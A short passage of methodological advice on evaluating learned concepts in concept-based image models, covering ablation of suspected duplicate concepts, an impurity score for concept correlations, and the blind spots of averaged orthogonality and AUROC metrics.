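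Researchers should delete suspected duplicates one at a time and then together, and delete random directions of the same length as a control. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, the concepts substitute for each other, and researchers should report their joint importance in the explanation.

Learned concepts should be related to one another as the true concepts in the images are, so the right correlation is not always zero. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes an impurity score for this comparison. One model predicts the true concepts from one another, and a second predicts them from the learned concepts. The score is 0 if the learned concepts carry no more information about one another than the true ones do. For example, if bald men in the photographs often have beards, the learned concepts for baldness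 and beards can be related to the same extent without raising the score. The score requires labelled concepts, so it cannot be applied directly to thousands of unnamed dictionary entries.

Researchers should also repeat these tests at several penalty weights and report the concepts that change most. Erogullari and colleagues' measure averages a concept's orthogonality over all the other concepts, so with 40 concept vectors, an exact duplicate lowers the concept's score by only about 0.03. Average AUROC can likewise stay almost constant while a single concept, such as "young", becomes much harder to recognise.
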